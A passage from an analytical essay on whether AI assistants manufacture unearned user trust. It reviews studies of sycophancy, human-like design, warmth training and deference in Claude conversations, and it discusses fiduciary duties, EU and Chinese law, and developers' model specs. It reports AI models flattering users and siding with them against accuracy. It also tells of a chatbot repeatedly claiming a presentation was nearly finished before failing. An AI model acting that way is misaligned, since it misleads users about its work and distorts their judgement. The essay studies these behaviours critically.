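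Similarly, Ana could agree to compliments after reading a plain explanation of how they affect people's judgement. If her provider had imposed the assistant on her, an explanation wouldn't be enough, because she would have to put up with the flattery to reach her savings. The provider would at least have to let her switch it off.

Even in version B, Ana's agreement would be harder to justify than the passenger's. He has nothing to decide until the plane lands, so he loses little by being unable to judge its safety, but Ana has to keep deciding whether to let the assistant manage her pension. Consent to a continuing power is valid only if it can be withdrawn. Manufactured trust makes this condition hard to meet even when leaving is easy, because Ana's confidence won't fall when she has reason to leave.

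She could consent more safely if she had another source of warning. For instance, an independent evaluator could write to users whenever the assistant's results fell below a certain level, and she could decide in advance to stop using it if she got a letter. She could then enjoy the compliments without relying on her own confidence to judge when to stop. Without such an arrangement, her continued use would be poor evidence that she still consented, and more effective flattery would make that evidence weaker.

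## What experiments show about design features that raise trust

The trust ratings for the four pension assistants came from an invented experiment. Researchers have begun to run real experiments, but they don't all measure the same thing. Some ask people how much they trust a system (stated trust), and some observe whether people act on its output (reliance). A few compare people's confidence in the system's answers with how often the answers are right, to measure how well calibrated their trust is. A design feature can change one of these measures without changing the others.

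### Human-like features

Anthropomorphic design gives a system human-like features, such as a name, a voice or expressions of feeling. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues argued that people treat computers as social actors, applying habits they learned with other people. Later experiments with robots and self-driving cars often found that human-like features increased trust. In one exception, Kim and McGill put human eyes on gambling machines and found that people who felt powerful saw less risk in them, while people who felt powerless saw more.

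The recent study closest to Ana's case is *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026). The researchers had 1,256 people use a financial decision-support system with different human-like designs. They studied how human-like the system seemed, how much people trusted it, and how risky people thought it would be to follow its recommendations. They distinguish cognitive trust, a judgement that the adviser is competent and reliable, from affective trust, which is based on a feeling that the adviser cares.

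They expected human-likeness to change perceived risk partly by changing trust. The size of this indirect effect is the effect of human-likeness on trust multiplied by the effect of trust on perceived risk. If, hypothetically, each extra point of human-likeness went with 0.5 points more trust, and each extra point of trust with 0.4 points less perceived risk, the indirect effect would be 0.5 × (−0.4), or −0.2 points of perceived risk for each extra point of human-likeness. Any effect that does not pass through trust is a direct effect.

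On average, people who found the system more human-like trusted it more in both ways, and therefore saw less risk in its advice. Participants who knew little about finance had more cognitive trust in a system that seemed human, and so saw less risk in following it, but for those who knew a lot, human-likeness increased perceived risk.

This suggests that human-like design reassures the people who are least able to judge the advice. But if the advice is good, a nervous beginner who comes to see less risk in it may be judging the risk more accurately than before. The model that Reani and colleagues tested has no variable for the quality of the advice, so it can't show whether the beginners were wrong to see less risk.

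It is also unclear whether human-likeness caused the trust. Reani and colleagues predict trust from how human-like each participant found the system, because two people can disagree about the same interface. Researchers can't assign these impressions as they can assign designs, so something else may explain both the impression and the trust. For example, someone who already likes chatbots may rate the same one as human-like, competent and safe.

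Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, compared the designs themselves and found no overall effect on trust. They worked at Google Research at the time, but their chatbot ran on the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. In their first study, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with it in their own languages for about four minutes about everyday topics such as food. On a questionnaire, three quarters of them rated it as conscious. But when they described in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5 per cent mentioned consciousness. Many more mentioned how the conversation flowed (32 per cent) or how fast the chatbot replied (22.5 per cent).

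Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used these answers to design a second study, with 2,400 people in six countries. Each participant talked to one of four versions of the chatbot, which combined two presentations with two manners. In one presentation, the chatbot had a robot emoji and a uniform, neutral delivery. In the other, it had a human emoji, a name such as Alex, informal language and replies that took varying amounts of time. Its manner was either factual, or warm and full of follow-up questions.

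People rated the version with both human-like features 0.39 points more human on a five-point scale than the version with neither. They then played a trust game with real incentives, deciding how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot. People entrusted practically the same amount to the most and least human-like versions. A study can find no difference because it is too small to detect one, but Schimmelpfennig and colleagues were able to rule out a difference larger than a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people vary). If the standard deviation were 30 points, for example, human-like design would have changed the average by less than 6 points.

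These features made the chatbot seem more human but did not raise trust across the whole sample. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that this is because people found the human-like versions no more competent or intelligent than the others. The features did make people write more, which a company might value.

The average may hide opposite effects in different countries. Brazilians reported more trust in human-like versions, while Japanese participants reported less trust in the version that looked human-like but had a factual manner. But each version had only about 100 users per country, and comparing three versions with the plainest one on six outcomes in six countries produces 108 estimates. Even if human-likeness had no effect anywhere, about five of these would be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level by chance. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues rightly call these results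 exploratory.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. One concerns financial advice and the other small talk, and people may respond differently to a chatbot that acts human when they have something to lose. A trust game also measures whether people expect the chatbot to return their points, not whether they would follow its advice. But if a company wants to know whether a name and a chatty style will increase trust in its assistant, comparing randomly assigned designs gives better evidence than correlating trust with people's impressions.

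Users can also choose an assistant's manner. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people sliders to change eight aspects of GPT-4.1's personality while discussing stress, a nightmare and a difficult team project with it. Participants valued the control, saw the agent as more human-like and reported greater trust. The study was small and exploratory. If such control makes users trust an assistant's advice more, that extra trust is unearned, like the confidence Ana might gain from a friendly tone she chose herself.

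### Flattery and agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how common it is and how it affects people in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and found that the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, using only posts whose writers forum users had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of these cases. They ran these tests in 2025, and developers have since released newer models, so the rates may have changed.

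The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum that they were wrong. In the other, 800 people described a real conflict from their past to GPT-4o and discussed it for eight turns. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

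People trusted the model more when it took their side. Cheng and colleagues measured performance trust, the belief that a model is capable and dependable, and moral trust, the belief that it is honest and has integrity. Both scales run from 0 to 7, according to the article's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). In the live conversations, agreement raised both kinds of trust by slightly less than half a point, or 8 to 9 per cent. It also raised people's stated likelihood of using the model again for similar questions by 13 per cent. This may not amount to the dependence mentioned in the article's title, because people may intend to return to a model they could easily replace.

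Agreement had a larger effect on how people judged their own behaviour. After the live conversations, people whose model had agreed with them rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right than the others, and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends. In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, the differences were 62 and 28 per cent.

That experiment also varied whether the replies were neutral or warm and human-like. The warm style had no significant effect of its own on trust. This fits the null result of Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, and suggests that telling people they are right raises trust more than sounding human does.

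In the other experiment with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. AI had written all the replies. Participants trusted replies more when they thought a person had written them, by 0.56 points for performance trust and 1.09 for moral trust. But when a reply agreed with them, it swayed them no less if they thought it came from an AI. A system can therefore influence people's judgement by telling them what they would like to believe, even if they trust it less than they would trust a person.

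Cheng and colleagues included no neutral condition because, they explain, people often took neutral replies as approval. It's therefore hard to say how much of the extra trust came from agreement, and part of the difference may reflect distrust of a model that criticised participants. This matters most for the live conversations, where the critical model was instructed to find fault whatever the participant had done. It was no more impartial than the flattering model, so participants who distrusted it may have had good reason to.

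*How AI sycophancy shapes learner autonomy in digitalized learning* looks at dependence more directly, in students. Those who found their AI tutor more sycophantic tended to regulate their own learning less, depend on the tutor more and have less autonomy. Students who thought their tutor challenged them showed the opposite pattern. These are correlations between students' perceptions, so they don't show that sycophancy made anyone dependent. Students who already relied heavily on AI may have used it in ways that encouraged it to agree.

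### Warmth from training

In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the warm and neutral replies had the same content, but a company that trains a model to be warm may not be able to change its tone without also changing the content.

For *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues trained models on answers rewritten to sound warmer. They asked for rewrites with empathy, reassurance and the tone of a trusted friend, but required every fact and technical detail to stay the same. The models still became less reliable and more sycophantic. Since the rewrites were supposed to preserve accuracy, the problem seems to come from what models learn along with the warm manner.

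This result concerns the models' behaviour, not people's trust in them, so it can't show that warmth manufactures trust. In the invented pension experiment, researchers could change the assistant's tone and accuracy separately, but a real company that trains its assistant to be warmer may also make it less accurate. Users who like the new tone might then trust the assistant more just as it becomes less trustworthy, even if the company intended neither change.

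### Length, confidence and readability

Mark Steyvers and colleagues studied calibration directly in *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025). They showed people language models' answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They compared these estimates with the model's confidence (the probability it assigned to its answer) and with whether the answer was right.

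In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people overestimated AI models' accuracy when they saw the models' ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Rewording the explanations to express doubt when the model was unsure brought people's confidence closer to the models' confidence and made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

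Wording can therefore help users decide when to trust a system, as well as inflate their trust in it. If Ana's assistant sounds certain only when it is likely to be right, she can use its tone to decide which recommendations to check. She can't do this if it sounds certain about everything, so the benefit depends on the company keeping the assistant's wording in line with how likely it is to be right.

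Users also need to be able to judge what they see. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 306 people translations presented as the work of a system called TransLingo. Some were easy to read but left out or changed more of the original, while the researchers had revised the others to be more faithful. Participants always saw the original text beside the translation.

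When the originals were simple stories, people rated the faithful translations higher for quality and reported more trust in the system's performance. There was no reliable difference when the originals were difficult literary and philosophical prose, where readers would have needed the most help. Mao and colleagues suggest that people may judge a difficult translation by how easily it reads, though they did not measure why the difference disappeared.

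The translation study suggests that when a subject is difficult, users who follow links to sources can't always tell when the sources don't support the advice. The invented pension experiment assumed that they could. Ana may open a link to a fund's prospectus, fail to understand it, and feel reassured because it is there.

Mao and colleagues also asked participants how willing they were to share personal information in six areas, including work, money and relationships. People who trusted the system more were willing to share more in all six. Sharing matters for power because information about a user makes it easier to influence her. But changing the translations did not reliably change people's willingness to share, even for the simple stories, where it had changed trust. So the correlation doesn't show that a company could get more personal information just by raising trust.

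### Which studies varied trustworthiness?

A test for manufactured trust has to vary both how good the system is and its design. Few of these studies varied both, and in most of those that did, quality and design changed together.

| Study | What the researchers varied | What they measured | Whether quality also varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reani and colleagues | Human-like design of a financial system | Stated trust and perceived risk | Not included in their model |
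| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | Human-like presentation and manner | Stated trust, points entrusted in a game, and engagement | Not deliberately |
| Cheng and colleagues, imagined disputes | Agreement, style and supposed source | Stated trust, intention to return and judgement of the dispute | Yes, but agreement always came with the worse advice |
| Cheng and colleagues, live conversations | Agreement | The same | No standard for which advice was better |
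| Ibrahim and colleagues | Warmth of the model | Reliability and sycophancy | Yes, as a result of the warmth |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Length and expressed confidence of explanations | Match between people's confidence and accuracy | Yes, since some answers were right and others wrong |
| Mao and colleagues | Readable or faithful translations | Rated quality, stated trust and willingness to share information | Yes, but the more faithful translations were less readable |

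The study by Steyvers and colleagues comes closest to applying the test for earned trust. Longer explanations raised people's confidence without any gain in accuracy, so the added confidence was unearned. However, the study measured confidence in single answers, not whether people who had used a system for months would trust it less if it got worse.

The imagined disputes also provide fairly strong evidence. If the forum's verdicts were right, people trusted the replies that took the participant's side more even though they gave worse advice, so the quality of the advice can't explain the added trust. But the researchers would also need to test disputes in which the participant was right and agreeing with her was good advice. If agreement raised trust by the same amount in both kinds of dispute, it would meet the first two conditions for manufacturing trust. If it raised trust more when the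 participant was right, people would be responding partly to the quality of the advice. The forum's verdicts are also only its readers' opinions, although Cheng and colleagues got similar results on how sycophantic models are when they used other people's judgements as the standard.

None of these results shows why a company includes a feature, which is the remaining condition. An experimenter can add compliments just to see their effect. Someone would have to examine how a company trains its models and uses its own test results to find out whether it keeps compliments because they bring users back.

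### Deference in conversations with Claude

Experiments that last a few minutes can't show what people eventually hand over to an assistant. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this handover in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which gave them access to data outsiders rarely see but also a stake in the findings.

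They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about the world are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. A single conversation rarely reveals someone's real values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, in three forms:

- Reality distortion, for example when Claude confirms a user's belief that the government is plotting against him.
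- Value judgement distortion, as when a user relies on Claude to tell her whether she is a good person.
- Action distortion, in which a user hands over decisions that depend on her values, such as what to write to a partner.

One version of Claude screened out clearly irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each form. In a test, over 95 per cent of the second version's ratings were within one level of a human's. That standard is lenient on a four-level scale, since a program that always answered "mild" would meet it for everything people rated none, mild or moderate.

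Severe potential was rare. The most common form, reality distortion, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential appeared in roughly 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5 per cent of those about health, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software. Sharma and colleagues point out that even low rates affect many people. If an assistant had 100 million conversations a day, 76,000 of them would involve severe potential for reality distortion.

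They also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and some had acted on them by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. In another 0.018 per cent, users seemed to have acted in ways that did not fit their values, such as sending a message Claude had drafted and then saying it wasn't really them. These figures are probably underestimates, since people who regret following an assistant's advice don't always go back and tell it.

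Users often asked for this kind of help, such as a judgment on who was right in an argument or a script, which they accepted with thanks. Distortion was more common when users treated Claude as an authority, were emotionally attached to it, said they couldn't manage without it, or were in distress. That fits the idea that trust gives a system more influence, but these are correlations. A crisis could make someone both more trusting and more likely to make a decision they regret.

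Sharma and colleagues then examined conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs up more often than average, which resembles Cheng and colleagues' finding that people prefer models that take their side. Only some people rate conversations, so these ratings may not reflect how most users felt. Users who gave a thumbs up may also have liked something other than the harmful part, such as having a message finished and ready to send.

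Training on people's preferences could reinforce deference, as it can reinforce flattery. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer and produces scores that help to train an assistant. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes gave a higher score to the answer with more potential for disempowerment.

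Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. New Claude models came out around then, but Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to them. The mix of people rating conversations may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more.

The study counts cases in which handing over judgement may have gone wrong, so these rates don't measure Claude's power over its users. There could be far more cases in which people have handed over judgement and nothing has gone wrong yet. Suppose Ana lets an assistant manage her whole pension, never checks its work, and gets excellent results that fit her values. Sharma and colleagues would not count her as disempowered, because they distinguish disempowerment from deference and from the loss of skills. But the assistant would still decide how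 much she has to live on in retirement.

### Evidence of benefits and limits

Some people feel that relying on AI gives them more control over their lives. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Between April and June 2025, they collected diaries, interviewed participants and observed them at home and at work. Several of the researchers work at Google.

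People most often reported a greater ability to shape their own lives. A woman in Singapore said AI had helped her communicate better at work and earn more. A father said he could now judge whether the clinicians treating his autistic son knew what they were doing. In such cases, a chatbot may make people less dependent on experts and officials, even if they come to depend more on the chatbot.

These benefits also made people tolerant of errors. A business owner called Rhonda (a pseudonym) asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to do it herself. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her with more important things, including leaving a religious cult. A medical student found that a chatbot had invented a figure in its investment advice, but this didn't make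 him more cautious. He said, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place."

Beacock and colleagues conclude that theories based on trust can't fully explain why people keep using chatbots. Their cases also show why falling trust may not reduce a system's power much. If people stay for the benefits, a company could keep them as customers even after losing their confidence. Whether it also kept its discretion would depend on whether they started checking for errors or just accepted them.

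The study can't show how often the benefits are real. Participants judged for themselves how much AI had helped them, and the sample included only daily users, so it left out people who had tried a chatbot and given up. Many participants also had doubts. One, who used AI to analyse data, caught himself about to ask it for a simple sum and worried that he was "getting dumb". Beacock and colleagues warn that feeling more capable may not mean having more skill or influence in the long run.

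Researchers have also found less evidence of harm than public debate might suggest. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on companion chatbots, separates risks that researchers have observed from those they infer from companies' incentives. Observed risks include unsafe replies in conversations about mental health and emotional reliance among some heavy users. The review treats the inferred risks as hypotheses that still need testing, not as established harms to the population. A company may well profit from making its users dependent, but this doesn't prove it has tried to or would succeed.

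The risk may be greatest for people who also report the largest benefits. In Beacock and colleagues' study, these people tended to have unpredictable lives and little money or support. They used chatbots more freely for sensitive matters and were more likely to have emotional conversations with them. One woman, who had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from her family and friends, used a chatbot as her trainer, nutritionist and adviser. It may have helped her a great deal, but on Emerson's account she also depends on it more than most users do, because she has fewer people to turn to if it changes or starts to give bad advice.

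## Holding power on the user's behalf: fiduciary duties, laws and company commitments

Someone who relies on a chatbot because she has few people to ask can't protect herself well by checking its advice or threatening to leave. Orphans with inheritances have long been in a similar position, and courts have protected them by imposing fiduciary duties on whoever holds power over them. The American legal scholar Jack Balkin, in *A Grand Bargain to Make Tech Companies Trustworthy*, describes a fiduciary as a person or business that must act in a trustworthy manner in someone else's interest, such as someone who manages other people's money or estates.

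A trustee who invests an orphan's money may make hundreds of decisions that she never approves or hears about. This is acceptable because he has to act for her benefit, avoid conflicts between his interests and hers, and account for what he has done. English courts have enforced these duties strictly. In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of Romford market for a child. When the landlord refused to renew it for the child, the trustee took the new lease for himself. The Lord Chancellor made him give up the lease and the profits, even though the child could not have had the lease anyway. He reasoned that if trustees could keep such leases, they would rarely get one renewed for a child. Because a court can't tell how hard a trustee tried to persuade the landlord, the rule removes his reason for not trying. It therefore deals with a problem that Baier described, that discretion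 lets people pass off bad conduct as honest effort.

### Government as a trust

Locke applied the same idea to governments. He based government on consent, but did not think consent lets rulers use their power as they like. In the *Second Treatise* he calls the legislature's power "only a fiduciary power to act for certain ends", and adds that the people may remove or change a legislature that betrays this trust. Because lawmakers can't foresee every emergency, he also allows rulers to act without the law's direction, and sometimes against it, but only for the public good.

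Locke argues that the people should judge whether a ruler has kept the trust placed in him, just as anyone who appoints a deputy judges whether the deputy has done well. He counts it as a breach of trust if a ruler uses public money and offices to corrupt representatives or steer voters, which would amount to corrupting his own judges. An AI assistant would have a similar effect if it shaped the standards by which its user judges it.

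For Locke, fiduciary duties limit power that people grant by consent. They can also apply without consent, since he thought parents hold power over their children for the children's benefit. The provider in version C could therefore owe Ana such duties even though she never chose its assistant.

### Information fiduciaries

*Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (Balkin, 2015) argues that the law should treat companies that collect people's data as fiduciaries. The proposal is partly a response to the worry that American companies might claim a constitutional free-speech right to use and sell what they know about people. A doctor has no such right to sell her patients' secrets, because of her relationship with them, and Balkin argues that some online companies have a relationship with their users that justifies similar limits. *Platforms as Trustees* (Haupt, 2020) quotes a definition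 in which an information fiduciary has "taken on special duties with respect to the information they obtain" in such a relationship.

Balkin (2020), in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy*, argues that digital businesses owe fiduciary duties because people depend on them and are vulnerable to them. The businesses use data to predict and control what people do, and they sell access to those people. Because the duties arise from this dependence, a business would owe them even to users who distrust it.

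Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, agree that the large platforms do harm that calls for legal intervention, but doubt that fiduciary duties to users are the right kind. Their best-known objection is that many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors owe their loyalty to the company and its shareholders. Directors can't easily be loyal to users as well if the company earns its money by watching those users and selling advertisers access to them. *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021) quotes Khan and Pozen as arguing that the model could solve only a small part of the problem, and only by "undercutting directors' duties to shareholders", undermining the principles of fiduciary law, or both.

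Balkin replies that directors' duties to shareholders already assume that the company will obey the law. A factory's directors may not poison a river to raise the dividend, and if a statute required companies to be loyal to their users, directors would have to pursue profit within that limit too. Banks that manage clients' money already owe loyalty to those clients while also having shareholders.

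This answers the legal objection, but a company whose income depends on a conflict of interest will still want to interpret its duties narrowly. Suppose the company behind Ana's assistant earns 120 euros a year from her. If she pays all of it as a subscription, the company loses nothing by recommending the best fund, but if it all comes from commissions, the company loses money whenever it recommends a fund that pays none. Fiduciary duties are therefore likely to work better when the law also restricts how companies earn money.

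Khan and Pozen also fear that the proposal would make people complacent about the platforms' structural power and lead them to give up on stronger public regulation too early. Angel builds on this criticism in her argument about AI. An assistant could be perfectly loyal to each of its million users and still decide which funds survive, because it owes no duty to the fund managers. Balkin sees fiduciary duties as working alongside competition law and other regulation, which is a fair answer as long as legislators pass those other laws.

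Legislators would have to act in any case. LPE Project's *Privacy legislation not common law duties* notes that no court had yet identified an information fiduciary under the common law (law made through judges' decisions), and argues that the proposal is valuable mainly as a model for privacy legislation.

### What the duties would require of Ana's assistant

According to Khan and Pozen, Balkin would extend the duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty from doctors, lawyers and accountants to digital companies. Ana's provider may already owe her some of these duties under financial law, whether it advises her through staff or software.

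The duty of care would require the company to test the assistant's advice on savers like Ana, repeat the tests whenever the model changed, and tell her which questions the assistant answers badly. Under the duty of confidentiality, an assistant that could read her mail might use her pension statements to advise her, but the company could not use her doctor's letters to decide which insurance to sell her. This duty would protect her even if she had carelessly given the assistant access to everything.

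Loyalty would make the most difference. An assistant could pass its tests while always picking, from twenty suitable funds, the one that paid its company a commission, but a loyal adviser would choose whichever fund was best for Ana. Fiduciary law often allows a conflict of interest if the person owed the duty agrees to it after a full explanation, so the company might keep the commission if Ana knew its size and accepted it. A strong duty of loyalty would also cover how the company keeps her trust, ruling out compliments that bring her back but make her check the assistant's advice less, unless she had knowingly asked for them.

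If the company took the commission secretly, it would have to give up the money even if the fund had done well, as the trustee gave up the market lease. We can use the game from Przepiorka and Diekmann to estimate how much this would help. When users handed over entire pensions, betraying them was worth 200 to the company and honesty only 100. If courts took away the gain in half of all cases, betrayal would be worth 100 on average, the same as honesty, so they would have to catch more than half of all betrayals to make honesty more profitable. If the company also had to pay a penalty of 200 when caught, the threshold would fall to a quarter. Catching even that many is hard if nobody outside the company can see why the assistant prefers a fund.

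In version C, the provider also depends on a developer. A trustee who hires someone to help normally has to choose and supervise that person with care, but Ana's provider can't supervise a model if the developer changes it without notice. Either the duties would have to bind the developer as well, or the provider's contract would have to require the developer to give notice.

An assistant that owes loyalty to a million users faces a problem that a trustee with one beneficiary doesn't. If it concludes that a fund is about to collapse, the users it warns first can sell at a better price than the rest. The law usually requires trustees to treat beneficiaries impartially. An assistant held to that rule would have to warn everyone at once, and the price might then fall before anyone had sold.

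### What the law forbids

Some laws already limit how companies may win or use trust. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behaviour. The prohibition has applied since February 2025, and companies that violate it risk fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It has several conditions:

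- The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour, by "appreciably impairing" people's ability to make an informed decision.
- It must lead someone to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- That decision must cause significant harm to someone, or be reasonably likely to.

A neighbouring provision, with the same threshold of harm, covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation. According to the recitals (the explanations that precede the articles), the provider need not have intended the harm, and lawful advertising practices do not in themselves count as harmful manipulation. Flattery that emerges in training is a difficult case because the article requires the technique to be purposeful. The European Commission accepts in its 2025 guidelines, which do not bind courts, that a system can learn manipulative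 techniques in training without anyone intending it.

The flattering assistant in version B would probably be legal under Article 5 if its advice were good, because the compliments might impair Ana's judgement but would not harm her. If they led her to accept the fund that paid a commission and cost her an extra 250 euros a year, a regulator would have to show that the loss was significant. It might point to the million savers who lose 250 million euros between them, since the article also mentions harm to groups. But a company could use flattery to gain a great deal of discretion before anyone suffered the harm the article requires.

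Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act has no such threshold. It forbids online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that "deceives or manipulates" users or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The Commission may issue guidelines on specific practices, such as making a service harder to leave than to join. But the article covers only platforms that spread users' content to the public, such as social networks and online marketplaces, so it probably doesn't apply to an assistant that answers each user privately. It also excludes practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers.

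In December 2025 the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, 120 million euros under the Digital Services Act, partly for its blue checkmark. The mark had once meant that the company had checked who was behind an account. X then gave it to anyone who paid, without meaningfully checking their identity, and the Commission found that this deceived users. People who still relied on the mark would have trusted an impostor who bought one as much as an honest user, so the trust it added was unearned.

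China has had rules on human-like AI services since July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published for comment in December 2025 covered services that simulate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. It barred them from using manipulative algorithms or emotional traps to lead people into unreasonable decisions. It also prohibited providers from making psychological control or dependence a design goal, and required them to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and to make it easy to leave.

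The draft came closer than either European law to regulating manufactured trust, because it regulated features by their purpose and did not require significant harm. But it probably would not have covered a plain pension assistant. The draft also banned content that endangers national security or damages the nation's honour, so a law that limits companies' power over their users can increase the state's power.

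### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise

Developers have also written down how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which the company published in January 2026 and uses in training, asks Claude to avoid sycophancy and not to foster excessive engagement or reliance when this isn't in a person's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, which is close to the endorsement test for trust. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other people to turn to. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude the way they return to a friend who is good for them, not out of compulsion.

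Elsewhere the document says that if Claude influences people in ways it would not be comfortable telling them about, this is a warning sign of manipulation. This resembles Baier's test of whether trust would survive disclosure.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains commitments by the company as well as instructions for its models. OpenAI commits to not allowing anyone to use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company added a section to the spec in October 2025 that discourages language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. Another section, "No other objectives", commits OpenAI to optimising answers for users' benefit, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) contrasts with optimising for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit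 the user.

OpenAI revised the document on 29 October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists its five core values as now being faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes how the model should use what it remembers about people. If someone who has said she wants predictable hours asks for help comparing job offers, the model may take that preference into account, provided it tells her so and lets her correct it. A user may also ask for a particular point of view, but the model should not adopt one just because she seems to want to hear it.

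Both documents differ sharply from fiduciary duties in giving more weight to instructions from those who build products with the models than to instructions from users. Anthropic tells Claude to trust operators, the businesses that build products with it, somewhat more than users. Claude should generally follow an operator's unusual instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for them, although users keep some protections that operators can't remove. OpenAI ranks developers' instructions above users'. OpenAI explains in the 2025 version that it gives developers wide latitude because it trusts that those who restrict users too much will lose out in an open market. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a comparison of the two versions, finds this hierarchy essentially unchanged.

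So Ana's provider could tell an assistant built on either company's model to discuss only the provider's own funds, and it may have a reasonable business reason to do so. A fiduciary would have to put Ana's interests first, or at least make the restriction clear to her. Competition also can't protect her in version C, because she has no other way to reach her savings.

### What an outsider could verify

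Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as these documents describe. On the day OpenAI published its revision, it changed a version of GPT-6 to reduce "overly flattering language", according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The change applied to people on free and cheaper plans, but not to the main model for Plus and Pro subscribers. Outsiders would need different evidence for different promises to judge how well a company keeps them.

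Some promises concern behaviour that anyone can test. For example, evaluators could ask the same question while hinting at different political views and see whether the answers change to match. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of tests that OpenAI built for this kind of purpose. An independent body could run similar tests with questions the company hadn't seen. It would also need to confirm that the model it tested was the one the public uses, with the same hidden instructions.

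Promises that leave more to a model's judgement are harder to test. Anthropic generally prefers judgement to strict rules because rules can't cover every situation, but it acknowledges that this makes Claude's behaviour less predictable and harder to evaluate. In a related complaint, Mowshowitz says many of the new examples in OpenAI's revision have obvious answers and don't show what the model should do in difficult cases.

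Even so, researchers could test whether an assistant meets a standard such as encouraging only reliance that people would endorse on reflection. They might ask a thousand volunteers to answer questions about a pension statement without help, give half of them an assistant for a year, and then test everyone again without help. Suppose both groups got 70 per cent of the questions right at first, but a year later the group with the assistant got only 50 per cent right while the other group still got 70. The researchers could show the first group what they had lost and ask whether the convenience was worth it. If most said no, the assistant would have encouraged reliance that its users don't endorse. But the company may have replaced the model by the time the year-long study ends.

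"No other objectives" is harder still to check, because it concerns why OpenAI trains a model as it does. Two companies could offer equally friendly assistants, one because users asked for friendliness and the other because it raised the share of returning users from 60 to 66 per cent. Testing the assistants could not reveal which company had which motive. An outsider would need records of what each company rewarded in training, which versions it compared before a release, and why it chose the one it did. Those records would also show whether a feature is there because it raises trust or use, which is part of the definition of manufactured trust. Companies have reasons to keep such records secret, but auditors could report on them without publishing them, as financial auditors do with a firm's accounts.

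### Can a company bind itself?

A duty can be binding even if it was taken on voluntarily. A lawyer can choose whether to accept a client, but once she accepts, she can't release herself from her duties just because they have become expensive, and her client can take her to court. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound", because anyone who can bind himself can also release himself.

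Publishing a promise lets users hold the company to it in public. A court might also treat a false promise as deceptive advertising, but that would be difficult to prove here because both companies describe their documents as aims that their models don't fully meet. The companies can also rewrite these documents without users' agreement. In October 2026, OpenAI moved its principle on controlling and communicating side effects from the highest level of its hierarchy, which nobody using the model can override, to a level that users can override. Mowshowitz regretted the change, although it may make little practical difference.

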